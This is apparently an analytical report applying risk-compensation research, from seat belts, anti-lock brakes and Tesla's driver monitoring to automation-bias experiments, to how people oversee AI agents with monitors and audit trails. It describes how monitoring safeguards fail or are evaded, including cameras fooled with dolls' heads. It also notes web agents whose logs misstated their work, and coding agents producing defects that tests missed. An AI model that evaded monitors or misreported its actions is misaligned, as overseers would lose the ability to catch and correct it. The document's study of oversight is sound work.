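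The result depends heavily on the projection. If the model predicts too few deaths for the later years, a real benefit will not show up. Leon Robertson objected in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that Peltzman had combined deaths he should have separated. A boom in motorcycling, for example, would raise deaths outside cars however carefully car drivers behaved. When Robertson allowed for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed measures he thought misleading, he found that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no effect on pedestrians.

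Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offset. According to a review by the Belgian research centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), Crandall and Graham found a partial offset using American data from 1947 to 1981. They added factors that Peltzman had left out, including car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. More pedestrians and cyclists died than Crandall and Graham would have expected, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars.

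Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask a student who handed it in today to redo it. He added that his critics accept the basic theory and disagree with him about how much drivers respond.

### Seat-belt laws

A seat belt protects only the person wearing it, so if belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die after a seat-belt law. Researchers can test this by counting those deaths.

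Britain made seat belts compulsory in January 1983. Harvey and Durbin analysed monthly figures from 1969 to 1984. According to Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, they found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause because other things could have changed in the same months. William Evans and John Graham found a similar pattern in the United States between 1975 and 1987. Deaths among car occupants fell by about 8%. In states with weaker enforcement, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

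Even if these figures are right, the offset is only partial. In the 1980s and 1990s, roughly 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died on American roads each year. A law that cut occupant deaths by 5% would save 1,750 people, so deaths among everyone else would have to rise by 35% to cancel the benefit.

In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav suspected that some earlier researchers had confused cause and effect. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which makes belts look harmful in a simple comparison of states. In their own data, covering every state from 1983 to 1997, higher belt use went with more occupant deaths until they adjusted for lasting differences between states.

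That adjustment can't account for conditions that change within a state. They therefore used only the variation in belt use that the laws explained, reasoning that politics, not the recent death toll, decided when a law passed. They found that a 1% increase in belt use reduced occupant deaths by about 0.13% and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside cars. When they repeated some of the analyses that had found compensation, the effect on other people also became insignificant. They think the same error probably explains why Garbacz, who had found little offset in 1985, reported an offset from seat-belt laws a few years later.

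Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. Weaker laws reduced them less, and how much less depended on the statistical method. Most estimates of the effect on deaths among people outside cars were indistinguishable from zero. A few showed an increase, for example when states strengthened an existing law and the researchers gave populous states more weight, so a small offset remains possible.

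Drivers could also have compensated in ways that mainly endangered themselves and their passengers. When Janssen asked Dutch drivers who normally did not wear a belt to wear one on a 105-kilometre motorway route, they drove faster. In a later test, people who had recently started wearing belts were still driving faster, and they followed other cars more closely. Pedestrian deaths would not reflect this, because motorways have no pedestrians. Such compensation could help explain why Cohen and Einav expected an increase in belt use from 68% to 90% to save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government expected 5,536. The gap could also arise because cautious people are more likely to obey a seat-belt law, and belts save fewer lives among people who seldom crash.

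Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, think the missing benefit is much larger. Estimates based on crash tests and police crash reports put the reduction in deaths from seat belts at 40 to 60%, while estimates from studies of state laws are about 5 to 10%. Maheshri and Winston attribute the gap to methods that look only at crashes, which cannot count any extra crashes that belts lead to.

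Most of that gap has a simpler cause. The large figures compare someone wearing a belt with someone who isn't, while the small ones describe laws that persuaded only some people to buckle up. Suppose a belt cuts a person's risk of dying by 45%. The stricter laws that Cohen and Einav studied raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, say from 30% to 52%. If nobody drove differently, occupant deaths should change by a factor of

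(1 − 0.45 × 0.52) / (1 − 0.45 × 0.30) = 0.89

which is a fall of 11%. The measured fall is between 5 and 9%. So between a fifth and a little over half of the expected benefit is missing, and behaviour can account for only part of that if cautious drivers were the first to comply. This is a rough calculation, but it makes a full offset unlikely.

### Anti-lock brakes and airbags

The evidence for a full offset is stronger for anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that a driver can still steer while braking hard. Aschenbrenner and Biehl studied a Munich taxi company that had fitted them to some of its otherwise identical taxis. According to Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference could have been chance. Their drivers went faster, took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often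 forced other people to take evasive action. In a further year of records, the two groups' accidents were equally frequent and severe, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more of theirs on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

The Munich study is unusually informative because it measured both driving and accidents. The drivers' behaviour changed, and the expected safety benefit did not appear. But the study covered only one company, and taxi drivers have more reason than most people to hurry. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid also based its account of the study on later books, including one by Gerald Wilde, whose theory of risk homeostasis the result supports. Sagberg and colleagues found a similar response in Oslo, where taxis with anti-lock brakes drove 2.2 seconds behind the car ahead, compared with 2.8 seconds for other taxis.

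Studies of crash records show how the brakes changed the kinds of accidents people had. Evans and Gerrish studied crashes in five American states. Kahane also studied American crashes, while Delaney and Newstead used Australian police reports from 1987 to 1998.

| Type of crash | Change with anti-lock brakes | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the car in front on a wet road | −32% | Evans and Gerrish |
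| Being hit from behind on a wet road | +30% | Evans and Gerrish |
| Hitting a moving car in front on a dry road | +23% | Evans and Gerrish |
| Fatal crash of a single vehicle on a dry road | +29% | Kahane |
| Running off the road | +36% | Delaney and Newstead |

Only some of these increases suggest riskier driving. A car that stops quickly is more likely to be hit from behind, even if its driver is careful, and on wet roads this alone cancelled most of the benefit. The increase on dry roads is harder to explain unless drivers were going faster or following more closely. Across all crash types, Delaney and Newstead found no net change in risk.

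Anti-lock brakes shifted risk from people outside the car to its occupants, the reverse of what Peltzman described. Farmer and colleagues compared General Motors cars from before and after the brakes became standard. Fewer pedestrians, cyclists and occupants of other cars died, but crashes that killed people inside the car rose 24%. Many of these were rollovers or crashes in which the car left the road. Drivers may have taken more risks, or they may have steered around an obstacle and then run off the road. In a later analysis by Hertz, only the increase in rollovers was still statistically significant, but it was large enough to cancel most of the brakes' benefit.

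The results for airbags are less consistent. Hoffer and Millner studied insurance claims for 21 car models that gained a driver's airbag. Relative to other cars, injury claims became more frequent for 16 of the models, and collision damage claims became more frequent for 18. Peterson, Hoffer and others later found that drivers with airbags started an unusually large share of the fatal crashes in Virginia in 1993. They concluded that aggressive driving had cancelled the airbag's benefit to the driver and increased the danger to other people. But in their year-by-year comparisons of insurance claims, airbags were associated with more claims in only two of four cases.

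In 2006, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering used data on individual drivers to study early airbags and anti-lock brakes. According to Maheshri and Winston's summary, riskier driving appeared to offset the technical benefit of these devices. In their 2026 paper, however, Maheshri and Winston criticise research based on individual drivers, because cautious people tend to choose both safer cars and safer ways of driving. They know of no such study that properly separates the driver's attitude to risk from the car's performance. This objection seems to apply to the 2006 study too, so that study offers less support for a full offset than the Munich study does.

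### Hedlund's four conditions

Averaging these results would be misleading, since the offset ranges from none detected to all of the expected benefit. Results for other equipment are also mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) cites one study in which helmets did not affect cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet.

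Hedlund's four conditions help explain the differences. In his account, people compensate when they notice a safeguard, feel its effect, have a motive to respond and are free to do so. Drivers notice brakes most easily because they can feel the brakes working. In an experiment with 81 Canadians, Grant and Smiley found that people who had been shown what anti-lock brakes could do drove faster through curves than people who had not.

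According to Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, a safeguard can affect people by changing the task as well as by making them feel safer. For example, better brakes make driving easier, and a helmet may be uncomfortable. Hedlund expected no risk compensation where someone tightly controls how people drive, but police rarely enforce traffic laws strictly, so drivers have a lot of freedom.

Racing drivers meet the first three conditions about as fully as anyone can. They know their equipment well, trust it with their lives and win prizes for going faster. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010) studied NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. The evidence for a large response is especially strong there, but it is a poor guide to how much ordinary commuters compensate.

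The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik expected more compensation when people had already been careful because of the particular danger that the safeguard reduces, and when the safeguard prevents accidents rather than only making injuries less severe. The second condition fits the contrast between anti-lock brakes and seat belts, but not the insurance claims for airbags.

None of these conditions gives a percentage, and a safeguard can work well even when people clearly notice it. Drivers almost certainly notice new street lights, yet in Elvik's review of many studies, lighting a dark road reduced fatal accidents after dark by 64% on average.

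### From brakes to monitors

Nobody has tested Hedlund's four conditions on people who deploy AI agents, so we can only infer that an engineer with a new monitor meets them all. A monitor that blocks an agent's actions while an engineer watches resembles the brakes in the Canadian experiment, because the engineer sees what it can do each time. If the monitor also replaces approval prompts, it changes daily work, so it affects even engineers who never think about risk.

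Elvik's point about earlier caution suggests that the response will be largest where a team had restricted its agent because of the risk that the new oversight addresses. Suppose a team has kept its agent away from the customer database because the agent might delete records. Once the team has a monitor that it believes will catch deletions, it may give the agent access, although the monitor does nothing to stop the agent from copying private data out of the database.

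Freedom to respond is probably the easiest condition for a company to change. Nuro, the self-driving company whose engineer left an agent running overnight, bans the most dangerous commands outright, no matter how much an engineer trusts the monitor. If Hedlund is right, such limits should preserve more of a monitor's benefit than warning engineers against overconfidence.

An audit trail that nobody reads should have almost no effect on the engineer, who may not remember that it exists. But the manager who approves the deployment sees it on a list of safeguards, feels reassured by it, wants the project to go ahead and has the authority to widen the agent's permissions. All four conditions hold for her, even though the trail has zero coverage. Any autonomy she grants because of it adds risk with no safety benefit, much as painted crossings seem to have made pedestrians feel safe without slowing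 any cars. A company therefore has to ask Hedlund's questions separately about each person who can extend an agent's autonomy.

### Where the comparison with drivers fails

Drivers are exposed to much of the danger they create. Someone who speeds because they are wearing a seat belt may still die in a crash, whereas an engineer is not hurt when their agent leaks a customer's medical records. Peltzman's reasoning implies that people compensate more when others bear the harm, so the figures for drivers may underestimate how much AI deployers compensate.

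Drivers get feedback about risk sooner than deployers do. A driver immediately feels the brakes grip and may have a frightening near miss on the same journey. A deployer sees an agent's extra work by the next morning, but may not discover a security flaw in it for months. This also suggests that deployers will compensate more than drivers and correct themselves more slowly.

Unlike most drivers, companies can write down a limit in advance, give someone other than the engineer the power to enforce it, and measure how often a monitor misses a harmful action. A company that did these things well might compensate less than a taxi driver, or grant only as much autonomy as its monitor's coverage supports.

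Drivers, like the pedestrians in Paris, can also change their behavior only so much, while a company adding agent sessions has no such limit. So even if drivers typically offset a third of a safeguard's benefit, we couldn't use that fraction to predict what a company will do.

The road researchers' method may be more useful to AI companies than their figures. They counted deaths among people whom a seat belt could not protect. A company could similarly count harmful actions of a kind that its monitor does not check, such as bad edits to project files. If these became more frequent after the company added the monitor, and the agent had not changed, the likely reason would be that people were taking more risks with the agent.

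The company would need to give the monitor to teams in random order. Otherwise the teams with the most dangerous agents would probably install it first, and the monitor would appear to cause harm, as seat belts did in Cohen and Einav's first comparison.

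## Field studies of drivers supervising partly automated cars

A partly automated car steers, keeps its speed, and brakes for traffic, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system can't handle a situation. The car industry calls this Level 2 automation, and examples include Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist. Seat belts and anti-lock brakes protect someone who still does all the driving, whereas the driver's job in a Level 2 car is much closer to that of an engineer supervising an AI agent.

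Drivers' attention wanders, so most of these cars have a second system that monitors the driver. Because this system can't measure attention directly, some cars sense whether the driver is applying light force to the steering wheel, and others use a camera to track the driver's head or eyes. If the system detects no sign of attention for long enough, the car displays a reminder, then gives stronger warnings if the driver ignores it. As a last resort, some cars slow down and disable the automation for the rest of the trip, which researchers call a lockout.

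Both the driver and the carmaker are deployers here. The driver decides how closely to supervise the car, and the carmaker decides how much inattention the reminders allow.

### Learning when the warning comes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on two month-long studies of drivers using partly automated cars. The first, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month while cameras recorded their hands, their faces and the road. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

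These cars checked for force on the steering wheel. The first reminder was silent, with a small icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing, a beep usually followed within about 15 seconds, and then a continuous tone, a slowdown and a lockout. The drivers received 3,858 reminders, 98% of which ended at the silent stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stayed silent, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
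| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

The first row understates how much the drivers changed. In week 1, most reminders appeared while the driver was touching the wheel but not moving it enough for the sensor to register. Combining the first and third rows suggests that reminders to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose from about 52 to about 189 per 1,000 miles. These figures are rough because some of the video was too dark or unclear to use.

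Mueller and colleagues concluded that drivers had learned the warning sequence and found "windows of opportunity" to do other things. In recordings around silent reminders, the share of time drivers spent on activities such as eating or using a phone rose by 9 percentage points between the first and last weeks. After a reminder ended, drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than they had at first.

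Lockouts became rarer, but they did not deter all drivers equally. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts. Three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, in two cases within two seconds.

### Do reminders give permission to look away?

Over the month, escalated warnings and lockouts fell but silent reminders rose. Drivers seem to have treated the beep, or the lockout after it, as the real limit. If reminders had simply taught them to pay attention, silent reminders should have fallen too. In an earlier survey that Mueller and colleagues cite, many regular users of partial automation found reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts far worse. Such drivers would have little reason to avoid a flashing light as long as they responded before the warnings escalated.

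The new pattern could still be safer than the old one. The cars displayed warnings for about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles in week 1 and about 17 minutes in week 4, based on the study's estimates of how long each kind of warning lasted. The total hardly changed, but by week 4 drivers had fewer long lapses and more short ones. Long lapses are generally more dangerous, because a hazard has more time to appear while the driver isn't looking. The researchers examined only the warnings and the ten seconds before and after each one, so they couldn't tell whether drivers were more or less attentive over whole trips.

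Even if drivers use all the time a reminder allows, the reminder may also not be why they look away. People tend to relax as they get used to automation that works well. Without reminders, the same 14 drivers might have kept their hands off the wheel for even longer. Every car had reminders throughout the month, so the study can't establish the first claim, that a safeguard causes people to grant more autonomy.

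A carmaker could test this on a closed track by switching the reminders off for randomly chosen drivers and telling them so. If those drivers watched the road more closely than drivers who kept the reminders, the reminders had been making drivers look away more. If they watched it less closely, the reminders had been helping, even though drivers had learned to work around them. Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier reminders and faster escalation might leave drivers less time to look away, but they hadn't tested this.

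### What a steering sensor misses

In the second study, *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvo S90s to 29 drivers around Boston for four weeks each. They measured how often drivers on highways did something that needed their eyes and hands, such as holding a phone or eating. Volvo updated the cars' software twice during the project, so the drivers fell into three groups. Only the last group had stronger reminders, with a picture of hands on a wheel, a change from amber to red, and increasingly urgent tones.

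| Share of driving time spent distracted | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either update (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| After the first update (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The drivers in the two earlier groups were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, and later more distracted. Those with the stronger reminders were distracted about a third of the time from the start. This doesn't establish that better reminders made them bolder, because their group differed in other ways. The researchers had told them more about the benefits of the automation and recruited them under a different rule, and they drove more than twice as much as either of the other groups. Ian Reagan, who led the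 study, says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that his team couldn't be sure the software explained the differences.

The figures for the two earlier groups are also fragile. Their last two weeks include only about 60 minutes of highway driving with Pilot Assist for the first group and 36 minutes for the second. Some drivers had largely stopped using it, so those who continued were probably the ones who trusted it most. Average distraction could therefore have risen partly because cautious drivers dropped out. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* earlier reported, from a study of ten Volvo drivers, that signs of disengagement more than doubled over the month. With so few people and so little driving, the direction of that change is more believable than its size.

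The stronger reminders may have worked as Volvo intended. Drivers who had them took both hands off the wheel for about 4 seconds at a time on average, compared with 11 seconds for the first group in its later weeks. But the sensor measured only steering force, so a driver could hold the wheel with one hand and a phone with the other without triggering a reminder. A driver who assumes they are paying enough attention because they get no warning makes the same mistake as an engineer who trusts an agent because its monitor has raised no alerts.

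Cameras that track drivers' eyes would capture more of the behavior that matters, including where drivers look. Reagan and colleagues cite several studies, including a 2021 MIT study by Alberto Morando and others, that found drivers spent more time looking down or inside the car when they used partial automation. In the later Tesla study, drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a silent reminder but 56% of the time during it, because many turned to the central screen where the reminder icon appeared.

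None of this proves that the drivers were in more danger. Eating while driving is presumably safer in a car that keeps its lane, and Reagan and colleagues accept that the automation might make up for some distraction. People may also switch it on when the road is quiet, which is when they would be most likely to eat anyway. Limiting the comparison to highways removes only part of this problem, since traffic varies on highways too.

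### Whether crashes became rarer

Insurance records cover far more cars than the month-long studies. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which works with IIHS, compared claims for cars with different combinations of equipment. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, according to AutoInformed. Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, added no measurable benefit.

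The results for older BMWs and Minis were similar. eDriving reports that cars with warnings and automatic braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. The reduction was 25% for cars that also had adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. Again, adding partial automation brought no further statistically significant reduction.

The claims didn't record whether the automation was on during a crash or what kind of road the car was on (CleanTechnica, 2024). If the system prevented some highway crashes, the many low-speed collisions elsewhere could have hidden the benefit. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore added police crash reports, which let her separate highway crashes from those on slower roads (Automotive Dive).

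The BMWs still showed no significant benefit from partial automation. The Nissans with ProPILOT Assist crashed less often on highways, but they also crashed less often on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or below, where drivers would seldom have used the system. So the automation probably wasn't the main reason. People who chose the better-equipped cars may have been more careful drivers, for example. Researchers make a similar check when they count pedestrian deaths after a seat-belt law, since seat belts themselves should have little effect on pedestrians.

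Road type can mislead even more when a company compares crashes per mile with its automation on and off. Suppose a driver has one crash per million miles on highways and three per million in town. She always uses automation on highways and never in town, and the automation makes no difference to her safety. Her miles with automation will still look three times as safe as her other miles.

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS (2024)). That fairly summarizes the crash records for these cars, but it doesn't tell us whether distraction cancelled a real benefit. To calculate that offset, researchers would need to know how many crashes the automation would have prevented if drivers had stayed as attentive as before, which the insurance claims data can't show. The data are relevant to the third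 claim, about total harm, but don't settle it, and they cover cars that are now at least seven years old.

### When Autopilot allowed more than its monitor could support

The clearest evidence on the second claim, that autonomy exceeds a safeguard's coverage, comes from *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes of Teslas equipped with Autopilot. They set aside 489, for example because Autopilot was off, another driver was at fault or there was too little information. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

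The investigators also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' systems. They found that Autopilot controlled more of the driving and was easy to switch on, which encouraged confidence, but its checks on the driver were weak. They called the result "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected the system to do and what it could do. Foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

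The mismatch between autonomy and coverage is well supported here because the investigators examined both. The crash count can't show whether total harm rose, since it doesn't account for how far people drove with Autopilot or how often they would have crashed without it. Other carmakers also had weak checks. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that IIHS rated 14 partial automation systems from nine brands and judged 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

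Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them new software. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks and, according to Teslarati, could eventually suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla thus responded to excessive autonomy mainly by strengthening driver monitoring. By April 2024, NHTSA had found 20 relevant crashes involving updated cars and opened a new inquiry, described in its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Tesla had told the regulator that owners had to turn on part of the remedy themselves and could easily turn it off, so many of the drivers who need that part most will probably not use it.

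### Tesla's looser supervision

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) (FSD), can change lanes, make turns and drive on city streets. Bishop (2023), in *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*, reports that around the start of 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, agreed with a suggestion to drop the steering-wheel reminder for people with more than 10,000 miles of FSD experience. NHTSA then asked Tesla about the plan. The suggestion assumes that experienced users need less checking. Drivers in the month-long Tesla study learned to avoid escalated warnings, but also spent more time with their hands off the wheel.

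In December 2025, a user asked Musk whether the newest version of FSD allowed texting at the wheel. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", and that safety experts called this illegal. Tesla's written rules still required an attentive driver in November 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). The company has kept human supervision as its formal safeguard while its chief executive has encouraged drivers to supervise less.

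Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners sleeping or not paying attention while the car drove, 17 of them posted in 2026. Owners have defeated the cabin camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves. One owner who sleeps while the car drives said, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." The videos can't show how common this is, especially since Lambert (2026), in *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*, describes people posting them for attention. The owner also credits the car's better driving, not better monitoring of the driver, so the explanation doesn't support the first claim.

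When a Tesla detects that its driver is drowsy, it can show a message encouraging them to "stay focused with FSD". Raja Krishnamoorthi, a US congressman, objected to this message in a letter to the transportation secretary. The message comes close to using oversight to justify more autonomy, because the car detects that the driver may be unfit to supervise and then offers a system that depends on supervision. Automation might still be safer than a drowsy person driving alone, but only if the driver stays awake enough to correct it. A study could test the message's effect by comparing how often drowsy drivers who see it crash or fall asleep at the wheel with how often similar drivers do when they are simply told to stop and rest.

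FSD can also fail to warn drivers when they need to take over. NHTSA has investigated whether the system detects that glare or fog has impaired its cameras and alerts the driver in time (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). Electrek reports that the regulator moved this inquiry to the stage that usually precedes a recall. The inquiry covers 3.2 million vehicles and involves nine crashes, one of them fatal. Drivers who look away because they expect a warning are most exposed to this failure.

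### Taking staff out of the robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, originally carried an employee who watched the car drive. The company removed these monitors gradually, starting about six months before June 2026, according to HNGN's *Tesla Expands Service of Unsupervised Robotaxis To Entire Austria [sic] Metro Area* (2026). On August 20, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without staff.

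The unsupervised mileage then rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by September 3, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. That day, Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can grab the wheel in an emergency, as a passenger in an ordinary car might. NHTSA immediately opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the Cybercab, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

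By November, Tesla was running Cybercabs in Dallas too. Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had supervising drivers because California requires them. So the amount of human oversight depends on state law as well as on how well the cars drive.

Removing an employee from the car removes a safeguard, so it is risk compensation only if Tesla did it because of some other safeguard. The company may just have decided that the software was reliable enough. A person in the car is also an imperfect safeguard, as a fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 showed. To judge whether the extra autonomy was warranted, we would need to know how often employees had stepped in to prevent a crash, and what prevents those crashes now.

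The public crash figures are not enough to answer this question. Osmonbekov cites 14 crashes in 800,000 miles by Tesla's Austin robotaxis, about eight times the average rate for American drivers. That comparison may overstate the gap because ordinary drivers often don't report minor bumps. The figure dates from February 2026, and by late July Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles without an employee in the car. At least 420,000 of the 800,000 miles must have had an employee on board, so the rate mostly describes supervised cars.

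On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving. A useful comparison would give crashes per mile with and without staff, on the same streets and with the same software version.

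## Laboratory experiments on supervision and delegation

In a laboratory, researchers can compare results with and without a human check while keeping everything else the same, which Tesla's figures don't allow. They can also plant a known number of errors and count how many of them participants catch. But sessions are short and participants have little to lose, so effects at work may be larger or smaller.

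### Watching automation that seldom fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people use a simple flight simulator in which they simultaneously steered, managed fuel, and monitored an automated system for detecting engine faults. For some people the system caught the same share of faults throughout, and for others its reliability kept switching between high and low. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system noticed about a third of the faults it missed, while the other group noticed about four-fifths.

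When people's only job was to watch the engines, they were very efficient at catching faults the automation missed, whether or not its reliability varied. Constant reliability therefore reduced people's checking only when they had something else to do. People supervising an AI agent are normally in that situation, since they usually use one to free up time.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested whether people miss problems that an automated aid fails to report and whether they follow its wrong advice, the two forms of automation bias. Some volunteers had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event that the instruments showed, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for volunteers without an aid. Volunteers with the aid also often followed its wrong instructions, even though reliable instruments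 contradicted them.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine work and reduced people's workload, but people coped worse when it failed. They coped worst when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions, which AI agents do regularly.

Poor checking doesn't necessarily increase harm. Suppose a team working by hand makes 10 mistakes in 100 jobs. An agent makes 4, and its inattentive supervisors catch only one, so 3 remain. The team is better off despite its complacency. But if it then gives the agent 100 harder jobs, on which the agent makes 20 mistakes, supervisors who still catch a quarter of them leave 15.

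### Doctors with flawed advice

Language models cause the same kinds of error in people trained to use them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases.

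Physicians offered unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered suggestions with errors in three cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. Some physicians may not have seen the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

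The trial had no group working without AI, so it measures the damage from bad advice, not the overall effect of having an adviser. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises other trials relevant to that overall effect. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2026 trial, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own.

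Explaining AI advice may not protect people from its errors. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

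These doctors all judged advice before anyone acted on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that people often assume such findings also hold for agents that take actions, but researchers have rarely tested this.

### When the tests pass

Programmers supervising an agent often have automatic tests to rely on. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each do six Python tasks with a coding agent. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, on two it had a defect that made the tests fail, and on two it had a "silent" defect that the tests didn't detect. The researchers had told all the participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

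Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share they fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so 39% is not a general measure of how well programmers supervise agents.

A visible failure may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Feedback may have helped more. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though some of that increase could be due to practice.

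The study also suggests that companies can't measure oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes. Participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed a silent defect, compared with 43% when they missed one. They may have been reading when they weren't typing. Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful than asking how confident they were. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding a defect could have made them feel more thorough.

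The study had no comparison group without tests, so it can't show that a passing test made people check less than they would have with no test.

### Showing people more of what the agent did

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better record of a web-browsing agent's work would help people see its errors. They first had 12 employees of a technology company supervise several tasks at once, using the agent's standard log. Ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the log recorded three items in a restaurant order when the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log.

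The researchers then designed a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the display but were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people is too few to measure these effects precisely. But if the pattern holds, a better audit trail could make a deployer more willing to extend an agent's autonomy without helping reviewers catch a larger share of its errors.

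It may be easier to prevent bad actions by agents than to help people catch them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents, with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help people to the same degree in stopping such actions once they were visible.

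### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

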